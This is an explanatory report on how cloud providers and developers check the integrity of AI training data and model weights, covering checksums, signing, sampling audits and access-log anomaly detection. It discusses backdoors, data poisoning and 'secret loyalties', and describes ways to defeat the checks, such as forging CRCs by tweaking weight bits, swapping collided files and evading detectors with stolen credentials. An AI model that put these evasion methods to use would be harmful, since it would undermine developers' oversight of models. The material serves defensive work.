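# Automated integrity monitoring of AI datasets and models by cloud providers

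## What a cloud provider hosts, what it can see and what integrity means

Cloud providers rent out storage and computing power over a network. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud are among the largest. Many AI developers store their training data with a cloud provider, train their models on its machines and answer users' requests from its data centres. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) attribute this largely to cost, since the most advanced models need data centres with tens of thousands of specialised chips.

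Integrity monitoring is the automated search for changes in a dataset or a model that nobody approved. A person may have made such a change on purpose, or a machine may have made it by mistake. A cloud provider is well placed to notice these changes because it stores the files and runs the chips. But the files belong to its customers, and it has promised, with few exceptions, not to read them. Most of what follows is therefore about how much a provider can learn about a file or a computation without looking inside it.

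The files are mainly datasets and model weights. Datasets hold the text, images or other records that a model learns from. Weights are the numbers the model learns from that data, which developers store in large files. During training, developers also save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights and the training state, so they can resume a run after a crash.

### What integrity means

For a cloud provider, integrity means that no unauthorised change or error has altered the data or the model. The term comes from information security, where integrity is a goal alongside confidentiality (keeping secrets) and availability (keeping systems running).

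Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, define AI integrity as a system's freedom from "secret or unauthorized modifications" that could compromise its outputs or behaviour. This covers the weights, the training data and the infrastructure that trains and serves the model. They think integrity gets too little attention. Companies already have a commercial incentive to protect availability, because an outage immediately loses them revenue. The research organisation RAND has published a framework for keeping weights secret, but Banerjee and Aarne know of no equivalent for integrity.

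Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks on integrity into two types. Model sabotage makes a model worse, for instance less intelligent or more expensive to run. Model subversion plants behaviour that serves the attacker. The easiest form to catch is a systematic political slant, because it appears whenever an evaluator asks about the right topics. A backdoor is harder to find because the hidden behaviour appears only in response to a particular input, the trigger. They worry most about "secret loyalties", where a model would scheme for its attacker across many situations without a trigger, though they treat this as a near-future threat.

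They consider sabotage relatively easy to detect because benchmarks and performance monitoring show the drop in performance. Banerjee is a little less sure in a shorter essay on the same subject. Some attacks could hurt a model in real use without lowering its benchmark scores, and even a visible drop may be hard to trace to its cause.

A definition of integrity based on secret or unauthorised changes covers sabotage and subversion but not a chip's accidental miscalculations. The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partners in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, uses a broader definition from the US intelligence community. By that definition, data in transit has integrity if it has "verifiably not been changed unexpectedly by a person or NPE" (a non-person entity, such as a program or device). This suits a provider better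 because an unexpected change to a file seldom reveals on its own whether malice or a faulty chip caused it.

### The four places where AI data and models sit

AWS undertakes not to access or use customer content without the customer's agreement, except to prevent fraud and abuse or to comply with the law. In AWS's *Data Privacy FAQs*, "customer content" covers the software, data, text and images that a customer uploads, along with any results that the customer computes from them. Trained weights are such a result, so they count as content, as the dataset does. The definition excludes resource identifiers, metadata tags, access controls, usage policies and permissions, so the commitment does not cover them.

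Object storage keeps files as named objects in containers called buckets. Datasets, checkpoints and finished weights are usually stored this way. Amazon S3, the AWS version, keeps metadata for every object. According to AWS's *Working with object metadata*, this includes the size in bytes, the date of the last change, the encryption status and, if the customer has switched on versioning, a version number. It can also include a checksum, a short value computed from the file to detect accidental changes. Anyone with permission can fetch these details without downloading the object.

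An optional service, S3 Metadata, keeps read-only tables of updates and deletions, including which account requested each one. The provider can therefore have a fairly complete history of a file's size, when it changed and which account changed it, without knowing anything about the file's contents.

The history is less complete if the customer keeps the default settings. AWS says that CloudTrail, its service for logging requests, records who made a request, the operation, the time and the parameters. But by default, according to AWS's *Amazon S3 CloudTrail events*, it logs only operations on buckets, such as creating one or changing its access policy. It does not log reads and writes of individual objects, such as the overwriting of a weights file, unless the customer turns that on and pays for it.

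A model registry is a catalogue of models. AWS's *Model Registration Deployment with Model Registry* describes the one in SageMaker, the company's machine-learning service, as tracking versions, training metrics and lineage (what a model came from). It also holds the approval status that determines whether a version may go into production. The weights stay in object storage. A registry entry contains the path to them and, optionally, their ETag, a tag that S3 assigns to a specific version of an object. It can also contain a digest of the software image that runs the model and a flag marking a training checkpoint.

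Most of this is metadata that a provider can process without opening the weights. The weakness is that AWS's *ModelPackageContainerDefinition* lists all these fields as optional. A registry entry with a path but no ETag shows where a file is stored but doesn't establish what it contains.

A training cluster is a group of linked computers, called nodes, each of which may hold several specialised chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs). In early 2024, Heim and colleagues listed what providers collect from these clusters, based on privacy policies and on conversations with large and small providers. For billing, a provider records which hardware a customer used and for how long. For maintenance, it records power consumption and the traffic between nodes, and some providers also record how busy each chip and its memory are. By design, providers typically cannot retain or inspect the code,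 the data or the settings of the training run. Heim and colleagues caution that even technical metadata, analysed closely enough, could expose details of a customer's data.

Hardware readings show much about the kind of work a chip is doing. For *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) read nine counters that NVIDIA's GPUs make available without slowing the job. The counters cover power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, memory in use, how busy the chip and its memory are, and the traffic in each direction between the GPU and the rest of the computer. Rahman and Tajdari recorded them once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models and trained a classifier on the results. The classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, without access to weights or data. This is partly because training includes a backward pass, which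 works out how to adjust the weights and takes about twice the arithmetic of the forward pass that produces an answer. When developers disguised their training as other work, accuracy on the most difficult unfamiliar workloads fell to between 43% and 87%.

The more important limit for integrity is that none of the nine counters contains a result of the computation. They show how hard a chip is working, but not whether its answers are right.

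**The inference service.** Inference is the use of a trained model to answer requests. The service copies the weights from storage into GPU memory, so the model exists in at least two places, and a check on the stored file does not cover the copy in memory. NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling* lists what an operator can monitor in a protected set-up where it has no access to the model owner's keys: service health, throughput, latency (the delay before an answer), GPU utilisation and application errors. The operator can monitor these without seeing the payloads (the prompts and answers). A model that has begun to insert flaws into the code it writes could still have normal throughput and latency, so someone would have to read its answers or send it test questions to find the problem.

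| Place | Visible without reading content | Requires reading content |
|---|---|---|
| Object storage | Size, dates, checksum, version, requesting account | Text of the documents, values of the weights |
| Model registry | Version, storage path, approval status, software digest | Whether the weights behave as the entry describes |
| Training cluster | Hardware rented, power, temperature, network traffic | Code, training data, results of the calculations |
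| Inference service | Health, speed, errors, GPU load | Prompts and answers |

Provider and customer are not always this separate. Heim and colleagues point out that some leading AI companies run their own data centres and others have close partnerships with a provider. A company that both owns the hardware and builds the model can read everything, so the right-hand column of the table rules out much less.

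### Three questions about a file

"Has this file kept its integrity?" is really three questions, and a tool that answers one of them can be useless for the others.

*Are the bits the ones that were written?* They may not be, because a disk can decay and a network can garble a transfer. Checking takes no understanding of the file, only a test of whether two copies match in every bit.

*Was the writer authorised?* Data can be intact even if the person who wrote it had no right to do so. Authorisation depends on accounts, permissions and approvals. It also depends on whether the person using an authorised account is the authorised person, which is hard for computers to determine. A storage system can't distinguish an engineer from someone who logs in with the engineer's stolen password.

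Integrity can mean that the content itself is sound. An authorised person can store a file that is wrong from the start, and the system will preserve the mistake. A sound dataset has accurate records and is free of data poisoning, the deliberate placing of harmful records in training data to change what a model learns. Sound weights are the numbers that correct training would have produced.

The NSA's guidance makes a similar distinction when it tells organisations that use third-party data to ensure that the data is not compromised when it arrives and that nobody can compromise it afterwards. Controls on storage and access address only the second requirement.

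Banerjee and Aarne regard poisoned training data as the main route for both sabotage and subversion. But a poisoned document that came in through an approved channel has not changed since it arrived, so its integrity is intact by the standards of file storage. The attacker has instead modified the model, which learns something from the document that its developer never intended.

### Verification and anomaly detection

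Monitoring tools work in one of two ways. Verification checks whether an item matches a known reference, such as a value recorded when a file was in good order. Anomaly detection compares events or data with a baseline, a record of what is normal, and flags departures without needing a reference for the particular item or a definition of the specific fault.

To guard against an attacker who swaps a model's weights for a poisoned set, Banerjee and Aarne recommend checking the served model at intervals against a reference hash. A cryptographic hash is a checksum designed so that nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same value. This is verification, and it works because finished weights should never change. Weights in training change at every step, so they have no stable reference hash. Banerjee and Aarne hope that developers will one day be able to repeat a training run exactly,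 which would let an auditor recompute the weights, but they say this needs more research.

Their example of a baseline is the loss curve. Loss is the measure of error that training tries to reduce, and developers routinely record it with each checkpoint. If somebody adds random noise to the weights, the loss jumps away from the expected path, so a developer can notice the change without knowing in advance what the right weights are. Someone still has to check the curve, and Banerjee writes in his essay that he would not be surprised if hurried developers skipped this.

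Verification cannot detect anything that went wrong before somebody recorded the reference, and it gives no protection against an attacker who can replace the reference along with the file. Anomaly detection can catch faults that nobody foresaw, but it also flags harmless cases that are merely unusual. The share of harmless cases it flags is its false-positive rate. The baseline can also become outdated through data drift, the gradual and usually innocent change in the statistical properties of data.

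Even a small false-positive rate can produce many false flags when a provider monitors many jobs. Rahman and Tajdari's tool, a trained classifier rather than an anomaly detector, mistook 3.06% of non-training runs for training, so a provider would expect about 31 false flags per 1,000 such jobs. Heim and colleagues thought that an error rate of 5% might already be too high for a system that reports customers to a regulator. An operator can raise the threshold to reduce false flags, but the system will then miss more real cases. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator to accept extra false flags in order to catch every hidden training run, and a provider to accept missing some runs in order to have fewer false flags.

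Verification is almost perfectly suited to checking whether bits have changed, because they can be compared with the original. It can partly answer the question about the writer. There is usually nothing to verify the soundness of content against, because nobody holds a certified correct version of a text scraped from the web or of a new model.

### A running example

In this example, a developer keeps everything with one cloud provider, and three things go wrong. The training set has 100 million documents and grows through routine deliveries from a supplier. The model has 70 billion parameters, or weights, which take up 140 GB at two bytes each. A checkpoint is larger because it also holds the training state.

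Someone steals an engineer's credentials, logs in and overwrites one of the finished weights files. The replacement comes from a model that the intruder trained separately with the same architecture, so it can be exactly the same size as the original.

*The faulty GPU.* One GPU in the training cluster sometimes computes a wrong result without signaling an error, a fault known as silent data corruption. Some wrong numbers end up in a checkpoint, which the training job saves as usual, under its own account and on schedule.

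*The poisoned delivery.* The supplier's next batch contains 250 documents that an attacker wrote to plant a backdoor, or 2.5 in every million. The number 250 comes from an experiment by Anthropic researchers, cited by Banerjee and Aarne, in which that many documents were enough to backdoor models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The model in this example is more than five times as large as the largest model tested.

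| Incident | Are the bits the ones that were written? | Was the writer authorised? | Is the content sound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwritten weights | They match the intruder's write and differ from the developer's | The account was, the person was not | No |
| Faulty GPU | Yes | Yes | No |
| Poisoned delivery | Yes | Yes, the supplier had permission | No |

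## Checksums, hashes and signatures on stored files

The first check on the developer's 140 GB weights file happens during the upload. According to AWS's *Checking object integrity for data uploads in Amazon S3*, the uploading software computes a checksum from the file and sends it with the data. S3 computes its own checksum from the bytes that arrive, rejects the upload if the two differ, and otherwise stores the file with the checksum in the object's metadata. Anyone who downloads the file later can request that checksum and compare it with one computed from their copy.

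AWS made checksums automatic for new S3 uploads in December 2024. According to AWS's *Introducing default data integrity protections for new objects in Amazon S3* (2024), current versions of its upload software compute a checksum for every file, and if older software sends none, S3 computes one from the data it receives. A checksum computed by S3 matches the received data even if it was corrupted in transit, so the customer has to compare it with a checksum of the original file to detect the damage.

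S3's default checksum algorithm is CRC-64/NVME, which produces a 64-bit value. Customers can instead choose CRC-32, CRC-32C, SHA-1 or SHA-256. On 23 April 2026, S3 added MD5, SHA-512 and three versions of XXHash, according to AWS's *Amazon S3 now supports five additional checksum algorithms* (2026). The choice affects how S3 handles very large files and whether the checksum can protect against deliberate changes.

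### Files that arrive in parts

Software normally uploads a 140 GB file in parts, several at once. With a CRC, S3 can combine the checksums of the parts into the checksum of the whole file. SHA-256 and the other hashes can't be combined this way, so for a multipart upload S3 hashes each part and then hashes the list of results. AWS calls this a composite checksum.

A composite checksum depends on where the parts begin and end. If the developer uploads the weights once in 1,000 parts and again in 2,000, S3 stores different SHA-256 values for two identical files. AWS warns that copying a multipart object in a single operation also changes the checksum, though the data stays the same. A monitoring job that only compared stored values would then wrongly report that the file had changed.

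The ETag that a model registry can record has the same weakness. For a multipart upload, it is an MD5 hash of the parts' MD5 hashes, followed by a dash and the number of parts. Someone who has the file but doesn't know how the uploader divided it can't easily confirm that the ETag matches.

For four of the older algorithms, including SHA-256, S3 expects the uploader to name the algorithm in the request that opens a multipart upload. If the uploader supplies a checksum only in the closing request, S3 accepts it without validating or storing it. The upload still succeeds, so a developer could easily believe that S3 had verified the file.

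### Random damage and deliberate edits

CRC stands for cyclic redundancy check. The algorithm treats the file as a very long polynomial whose coefficients are the file's bits, and divides it by a fixed polynomial of degree 64. The 64-bit remainder is the checksum. The arithmetic has no carrying, so adding two strings of bits is the same as the operation XOR, which gives 1 wherever the two strings differ. (Real CRCs also invert some bits at the start and end, which makes no difference to the argument.)

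Damage to a file M can be written as a pattern E with a 1 at every position where a bit has flipped. The damaged file is M XOR E, and its remainder is the remainder of M XOR the remainder of E. The checksum therefore stays the same only if E is an exact multiple of the divisor. Of the 2^n possible patterns for an n-bit file, 2^(n−64) are multiples, so damage that scrambles the file at random escapes detection with a probability of about 2^−64, or 5 in 10^20. If a storage system garbled a trillion files this way, the chance that the CRC would miss at least one would be about 1 in 18 million. The CRC always detects a single flipped bit or any burst of errors no longer than 64 bits.

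Someone who edits a file on purpose can choose E, and the same XOR property lets them calculate how it will affect the CRC and then compensate for it. The early Wi-Fi security protocol WEP relied on a CRC to detect tampering, and an analysis at cypherpunks.ca calls CRCs "useless against malicious errors" for this reason. Nayuki's *Forcing a file’s CRC to any value* includes a program that gives a file any chosen CRC-32 by altering four bytes.

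By the same algebra, an editor can match a 64-bit CRC by changing eight bytes, or four of the 70 billion weights in the developer's model. Four weights with arbitrary values might stand out or disturb the model, but the editor can avoid this by spreading the correction over the lowest-order bits of a few more than 64 weights. Finding which bits to flip means solving 64 linear equations, which a laptop does instantly.

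For a cryptographic hash such as SHA-256, the best known way to find a second file with the same value as a given file is to try about 2^256 candidates. AWS's *Efficiently verify Amazon S3 data at scale with compute checksum operation* says MD5 and SHA-1 also give strong guarantees against deliberate modification. This overstates their security, because researchers have built pairs of different files with the same MD5 or SHA-1 value. Nobody can yet use that method to match a file that already exists, so it is little use to an outside intruder. But an insider could prepare a harmless file and a harmful one with the same value, get approval for the harmless one and swap them later.

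| Algorithms in S3 | Whole-file value when a file arrives in parts | Can stop a deliberate editor |
|---|---|---|
| CRC-64/NVME, CRC-32, CRC-32C | Yes | No |
| XXHash64, XXHash3, XXHash128 | No | No |
| MD5, SHA-1 | No | Not one who prepared both files in advance |
| SHA-256, SHA-512 | No | Yes, if the editor can't change the reference |

The condition in the last row matters more than the algorithm. The intruder with the engineer's password doesn't have to make the replacement weights match the old checksum. The account has permission to write, so S3 accepts the new file, computes a fresh checksum and stores it in the metadata, and every later download passes the check. S3's stored checksum, even if it is a SHA-256 value, shows only that the file is the one somebody last wrote.

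### Checking a file again after months in storage

AWS says that S3 periodically checks the integrity of stored data, which guards against decaying disks. Since August 2025, customers have also been able to request checks, according to AWS's *Amazon S3 introduces a new way to verify the content* (2025). The customer supplies a list of objects, or names a bucket and some filters, and picks an algorithm. S3 then reads each object and computes its checksum, without the customer downloading anything. One job can cover billions of objects. It can also compute a whole-file SHA-256 for a file uploaded in parts, which S3 doesn't offer at upload.

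The output is a table with one row per object, giving its name, version, checksum and whether the task succeeded. It has no column for whether the file is intact, so the customer has to compare each checksum with one recorded earlier. AWS's *Checking object integrity for data at rest in Amazon S3* assumes that customers keep those earlier checksums in their own databases.

The developer can catch the overwritten weights by comparing hashes. Suppose the developer computes a SHA-256 hash when training ends and saves it in a separate account that the engineer can't write to. The next hashing job returns a different value, which exposes the swap. This check depends on where the developer keeps the reference hash. Sample code from AWS can attach the whole-file hash to the object as a tag. That is convenient and good enough against accidents, but an intruder who can replace the file can probably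 replace its tag as well.

AWS's *Compute checksums* lists practical limits on the job. The table can take a few hours to arrive, or up to a week for files in two of the archive storage classes, so users could be served a model with an intruder's weights for some time before anybody knows. If the customer's list leaves out version numbers, S3 checks only the latest version of each object. The job also can't read files that S3 encrypted with a key the customer supplies for each request and AWS doesn't keep, so customers who use such keys to keep the provider out have to hash those files themselves.

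When a checksum mismatch shows that a file has changed, the next step is to find a good copy. *Checksum Verification*, from the long-term digital preservation service DuraCloud, describes comparing the checksums of a file and its replica, identifying the valid one and uploading it over the bad one. This works well when disk decay damages one copy. An automatic replica is less useful against an intruder who replaces a model's weights, because the replication service would treat the new weights as an ordinary update and copy them too.

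Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure check uploads in much the same way as Amazon S3 but leave somewhat more to the customer. Google Cloud's *Data validation and change detection with checksums* recommends CRC-32C, which is half as long as S3's default, so it misses random damage about once in 4 billion cases. Google's servers validate an upload if the customer sends a checksum. They don't validate a request to join separately uploaded pieces into one object, so the customer has to check the result. On download, Google sends the stored checksum with the file, but some of its client libraries don't check the file against it.

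Microsoft's *Structured Body format* describes an optional Azure transfer format that divides data into segments, normally of 4 MiB, and adds a CRC-64/NVME checksum to each. Azure automatically stores an MD5 hash only for files under 64 MB, according to an answer on the Microsoft Q&A support forum, *md5 hash calculation for large files*. For a larger weights file, the customer would have to compute the hash and attach it.

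Customer-side software can also skip the check. NVIDIA's *Checksum Support Reference* covers a client program that reads from many kinds of storage, one of which ignores checksums without warning. For downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the client checks only the file size, so it would miss the intruder's replacement, which is the same size as the original.

### Sampling a file instead of reading all of it

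Reading an entire dataset of several petabytes takes time and money. A provider can instead record a hash for every block and later check a random selection. If a fraction f of the blocks has changed, c blocks chosen independently at random are all intact with probability (1 − f)^c, so the audit finds at least one altered block with probability 1 − (1 − f)^c.

| Share of blocks altered | Chance that 460 checks find one | Checks needed for a 99% chance |
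|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 459 |
| 0.1% | 37% | about 4,600 |
| 0.01% | 4.5% | about 46,000 |
| One in a million | 0.05% | about 4.6 million |

The formula doesn't depend on file size, so 460 checks work as well on a petabyte as on a gigabyte if the same share of blocks has changed. The developer's weights make 140,000 blocks of 1 MB, so 460 checks cover a third of one percent of the file. The intruder's replacement differs in practically every block, so the first check would find it. The first check should also detect a stolen model that an attacker has trained a little further to plant a backdoor, because further training normally changes almost all the weights.

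Sampling is poor at finding small edits. An attacker who changes a few weights inside one block has a 99.7% chance of escaping detection in an audit of 460 blocks. The last row of the table is worse than it looks, because the formula allows the same block to be drawn twice. If one block in a file of exactly a million is altered, an auditor who never repeats a block must check 990,000 blocks, nearly the whole file, for a 99% chance of finding it.

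If somebody edited 250 of the 100 million documents in a dataset, checking 460 randomly chosen documents would have about a 0.1% chance of finding an edited one. To reach 99%, the developer would have to check 1.8 million documents, which is still less than 2% of the collection. Repeated audits also help if the altered blocks stay in place and each audit selects blocks afresh in a way the attacker can't predict. A daily audit of 460 blocks would have about a 15% chance of finding a change to one block in a million within a year.

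These checks assume that whoever reads the blocks is trustworthy. In S3's batch job, AWS reads them and the customer relies on AWS's table. That is reasonable protection against a bad disk or an outside intruder, but it does not protect against a provider that has lost the data and wants to hide the loss.

Cryptographers have designed protocols called proofs of data possession for that case. Before uploading a file, the owner uses a secret key to compute a short tag for each block, then uploads the tags with the file. The owner can then delete the local copy and keep only the key. For each audit, the owner sends the provider a random list of block numbers, each with a random multiplier. The provider multiplies each listed block by its multiplier and adds up the results, does the same with the tags, and returns the two short totals. The owner uses the key to check whether the totals are consistent.

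A provider that has lost or changed one of the listed blocks can't produce a valid pair without forging a tag, and it can't reuse an old answer because the multipliers are new every time. The odds in the table above apply here too, since the provider doesn't choose the blocks or the multipliers. Related protocols, called proofs of retrievability, add an error-correcting code to the file before upload. The owner can then rebuild a few lost blocks, so the audit only has to catch damage too extensive to repair, which sampling detects well.

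### Signing a model

Keeping the reference hashes in a separate account protects them, but it doesn't help someone who downloads the model and can't access that account. A digital signature, which is a value made with a private key, lets anyone with the matching public key confirm that the key's holder approved exactly this content.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a standard for signing AI models called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens et al., 2025) describes a small signature file that is stored alongside the model and leaves the weights unchanged.

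Signing starts with a manifest, which lists every file in the model and its hash. The files include the configuration and the tokenizer (which splits text into units the model can process) as well as the weights. According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025), signing each file separately instead of signing one manifest would let someone combine validly signed files from different versions into a model that nobody approved.

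The manifest also makes hashing faster. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), published by the Coalition for Secure AI, an alliance of AI and security companies, recommends hashing very large files in portions, which many processor cores can do at once. If one core hashes 1 GB a second, the 140 GB model takes 140 seconds on one core and 10 seconds on fourteen. Someone who uses only some of the files can verify just those.

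The signing program then signs the whole manifest with a private key. The key can be the organisation's own, with or without a certificate, and since version 1.1 of the software it can be stored on a hardware device. The recommended option is Sigstore, a free service, so developers don't have to keep a long-lived key that an attacker could steal. The signer logs in through a provider such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft, and Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate that ties the signature to that identity.

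Sigstore also records every signing in a public log. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* presents this as protection against a rogue insider who releases a model under the company's name. The log makes such a release discoverable but doesn't prevent it, so the protection depends on somebody at the company checking the log. Red Hat's *rh-model-signing* advises signers to watch the log for unexpected uses of their identity, and mentions an automatic monitor still in development. A developer that doesn't want a public trace of its unreleased models can sign with its own key or run a private copy of Sigstore.

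To verify a signed model, the user gives the program the model, the signature file and the identity of the expected signer. The identity is needed because anyone can sign a model, so a valid signature alone does not show that it came from the right source. The program checks the signature, recomputes the hash of each file and compares the results with the manifest. When Red Hat tested this on a small IBM model, verification succeeded at first and failed after a tester deleted the configuration file, so the check detects missing files as well as altered ones.

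The best time to verify model files is just before the weights are loaded from disk into memory, because the files can change in the long period after download. For now, someone has to remember to run the verification program. In OpenSSF's *Signing the Future* (2026), a July podcast interview, Mihai Maruseac, who leads the foundation's AI working group, said frameworks such as PyTorch might verify files automatically in future.

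### Who signs, and what about datasets

NVIDIA was the first large adopter. According to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, it has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, just before publication. The Coalition for Secure AI would also like models to be signed when training ends, because an insider could alter them between then and publication. NVIDIA instructs users to download the model, the signature and the certificate for checking it from NGC. A user who fears that an attacker has taken over the catalogue should get the certificate from somewhere else.

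Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, signs models on behalf of the uploader. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype in which the normal upload tool signs the model in the background, using the identity of the uploader's Kaggle account. Kaggle then verifies the signature and displays the result. By July 2026, Maruseac described both steps as working parts of Kaggle's software. The main benefit is protection against impersonation. Maruseac points out that several Hugging Face accounts offer models called Llama. One belongs to Meta, which makes Llama, while security researchers run others to show that a model's name doesn't prove who published it.

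The signing tools are still at an early stage. IBM signs its Granite models, but its *Signature verification* describes the feature as experimental, and the signing package's October 2025 release carried an "alpha" label.

Signing is less developed for datasets than for models. The OMS format can list a dataset's files next to the weights, and Maruseac says that the program needs almost no changes to handle datasets, because it treats a model as a folder of files. But full support for signed datasets is planned for version 2, which is waiting for agreement on a single file to hold several signed claims, for example that one model is a compressed copy of another, or that a model reached a certain score on a test. Chuvakin (2025), writing for Google Cloud in *Same same but also different*, calls version control less mature for AI datasets than for software code.

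A SHA-256 value takes 32 bytes, so a manifest with one entry for each of the developer's 100 million documents would hold 3.2 GB of hashes. One solution is to hash files that each contain many documents. Another is a hash tree, which hashes each document, then combines the hashes in pairs until a single root hash remains. The developer signs only the root. To prove that one document belongs to the set, the developer supplies the 27 neighbouring hashes along the path to the root, which take up less than a kilobyte.

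The developer can sign a separate manifest for each new delivery, and the earlier manifests remain valid. If the supplier also signs, the developer can later show which documents came from whom. That would help trace the source of the 250 poisoned documents after someone discovered them, but it wouldn't help detect them.

### Old versions, locks and ledgers

Checksums and signatures can reveal that a model's weights have been overwritten, but they can't restore the originals, as object versioning can. With versioning on, Amazon S3 keeps the old file when someone writes a new one under the same name, and an ordinary deletion only hides the file. An intruder using a stolen account could still permanently delete the old version if the account has permission to do so.

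Write-once retention removes that possibility. Amazon S3's Object Lock protects a particular version of a file from deletion or change until a set date. In its weaker mode, users with a special permission can lift the lock early, but in the stricter mode not even the account's owner can. Azure and Google Cloud offer comparable locks.

A lock protects the old version but doesn't stop anyone from writing a new one. A server that requests the weights by name alone gets the latest version, which after the attack is the intruder's. The developer therefore has to configure the server to request a specific version, and a model registry entry that contains only a path doesn't do this. The batch job also checks the latest version unless it is given version numbers, so the developer could have an intact locked copy that neither the server nor the monitoring reads.

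Locks also increase storage use. A developer who saved a checkpoint every hour for a month and locked them all would have to store at least 100 TB. A sensible compromise might be to lock finished models, dataset deliveries and an occasional checkpoint, and let the rest expire.

A ledger protects the record of past events. Sigstore's log is one example, and a provider or developer could keep a private ledger that records each new file, its hash and the account that wrote it. The usual design is a hash tree over all the entries, and the operator signs the root each time the ledger grows. If someone removes or rewrites an entry, the root changes, and anyone who kept an old signed root can prove that the new ledger doesn't contain the old one. The operator could still show different ledgers to different people, so outsiders need to compare the roots they receive.

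This problem has come up on a small scale in the design of OMS. One proposal for its combined file puts each signed claim on its own line. Maruseac objects that somebody could delete a line and every remaining signature would still be valid.

### What a matching hash leaves open

A signature doesn't show whether a file's contents were correct when it was signed. The Coalition for Secure AI states that signing doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. If a faulty GPU puts wrong numbers into a checkpoint before the training job hashes and signs it, the checkpoint will still pass verification. So will files that were poisoned before their supplier signed and uploaded them.

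Signing checkpoints can catch changes made after saving. Maruseac mentions cases in which interns sabotaged other interns' training by tampering with a checkpoint from which the run then restarted. If the training job signs each checkpoint when saving it and verifies the signature before resuming, this kind of sabotage fails unless the saboteur can also sign checkpoints.

If an engineer signs models through Sigstore with a login that an intruder has stolen, the intruder can sign a replacement model too. The verification program would accept it, and only the entry in Sigstore's log would reveal the substitution. Sigstore can also tie a signature to an automated job instead of a person. If the developer deploys only weights signed by its release job, the intruder would need to take over that job as well.

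Legitimate changes to a model also cause hash mismatches. Fine-tuning (further training on new examples) changes the weights, and quantisation (storing them with fewer bits to save memory) changes all of them. Quantising the developer's model from two bytes per weight to half a byte shrinks it from 140 GB to 35 GB, and the original's hashes no longer match. A provider that checks only against those hashes cannot tell an approved quantised copy from a sabotaged one. Fine-tuning that stores its changes in a small separate file, called an adapter, is an exception, because the original weights still match their hashes.

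The Coalition for Secure AI wants the producer to sign every derived model anew. The signature can include a claim about the model's ancestry, such as that it is a quantised copy of a particular signed original. An auditor can often test that claim by repeating the quantisation with the same settings and comparing hashes. Repeating a fine-tuning run takes more computation and may not produce the same bits, so the auditor has to trust the signer. Derived files need their own protection. A 2026 draft by Sharif for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which proposes separate signatures for quantised weights, cites research in which malicious changes to quantised models succeeded 88.7% of the time while passing standard security checks.

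Even when the server checks a file just before loading it, somebody could swap the file if the server reads it once to verify it and again to load it. Hashing the bytes as they load closes that gap. The copy in GPU memory may then stay there for weeks and needs the periodic rechecks that Banerjee and Aarne recommend. The file's hash may not work for these rechecks, because the server often rearranges the weights or converts them to another number format as it loads them. The operator therefore has to record a new reference from memory immediately after a verified load. Whoever runs the rechecks also needs to be able to read that memory, so a provider that has promised to stay out of its customers' computations would have to leave this check to the customer or get permission to run it.

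## Spotting unusual writes in access logs

A hash comparison would show that the intruder replaced the developer's weights, but only once somebody runs it, and it wouldn't show which account made the change. The storage service can log the account, time and network address of every write as it happens. A log-based detector searches those records for writes that depart from normal behaviour. It uses only metadata, so a provider can run it without opening the files.

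If an intruder logs in with an engineer's password, their writes pass every permission check. They can be detected only if they use the account differently from the engineer.

### From a log entry to an alert

Cloud logs separate changes to settings from operations on stored files. AWS calls these management events and data events. Changing a bucket's access policy is a management event, and overwriting a weights file is a data event.

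Amazon GuardDuty is AWS's threat-detection service. According to AWS's *GuardDuty S3 Protection*, an optional part of the service analyses data events from all of a customer's S3 buckets in a region, including requests to read, write, list and delete objects. The customer doesn't have to turn on object-level logging in CloudTrail for this.

GuardDuty uses several features of each request. AWS's *GuardDuty S3 Protection finding types* lists the user, location, type of request (the API), bucket and number of calls. AWS's *Finding details* adds the organisation that runs the caller's network and the user agent (the software that sent the request). GuardDuty looks up the location from the caller's IP address in a commercial database, which is very accurate for countries but less consistent for smaller areas.

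To learn a baseline, GuardDuty records how often each feature value occurs. It keeps separate profiles for the whole account, each identity and each bucket, and labels past behaviour as frequent (daily to weekly), infrequent (a few times a month) or rare (less than once a month). A request can be normal in one profile and new in another. Suppose the engineer writes to a test bucket every day, and only an automated release job writes to the bucket of finished weights. A write to the finished weights with the engineer's credentials would look ordinary in the account's profile, where writes are frequent, but new in the bucket's profile.

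A machine-learning model then decides whether the combination is strange enough to report. When AWS (2022) introduced this method for S3, it said the model makes probabilistic predictions about read, write and delete requests, but it didn't publish a formula or threshold. The alert, which AWS calls a finding, names the riskiest request and lists other unusual requests that the same identity made around the same time. It also marks which features were new, so an investigator can see, for example, that the engineer's account had never connected from that network.

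If the intruder works from a home computer in another country, the location and network will be new, so the model has a good chance of flagging the write. If the intruder has planted malware on the engineer's laptop, the model has far fewer anomalies to detect, because the address, software and account all match the baseline.

AWS also sells a simpler detector, CloudTrail Insights, which counts calls and errors regardless of who made them. In November 2025, AWS extended it to data events, so that it can catch, for example, a surge in deletions of S3 objects (AWS, 2025). Insights compares the current rate with a baseline, which according to AWS is the average of the daily baselines over roughly the seven days before the unusual activity began. When the rate departs from this baseline, CloudTrail records an event and supplies the relevant log entries. Insights would probably miss the intruder's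 replacement of a single file, because it hardly changes the rate.

### Why a strange write ranks below a strange deletion

By default, GuardDuty rates an anomalous write as medium severity and an anomalous deletion as high. It also gives a high rating to unusual reads that look like data theft, unusual changes in access permissions, and write requests from addresses on a list of known malicious ones.

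The ranking makes sense for a general security service. Customers routinely write new files to storage, while a burst of deletions is less common and may mean that somebody is destroying the customer's data.

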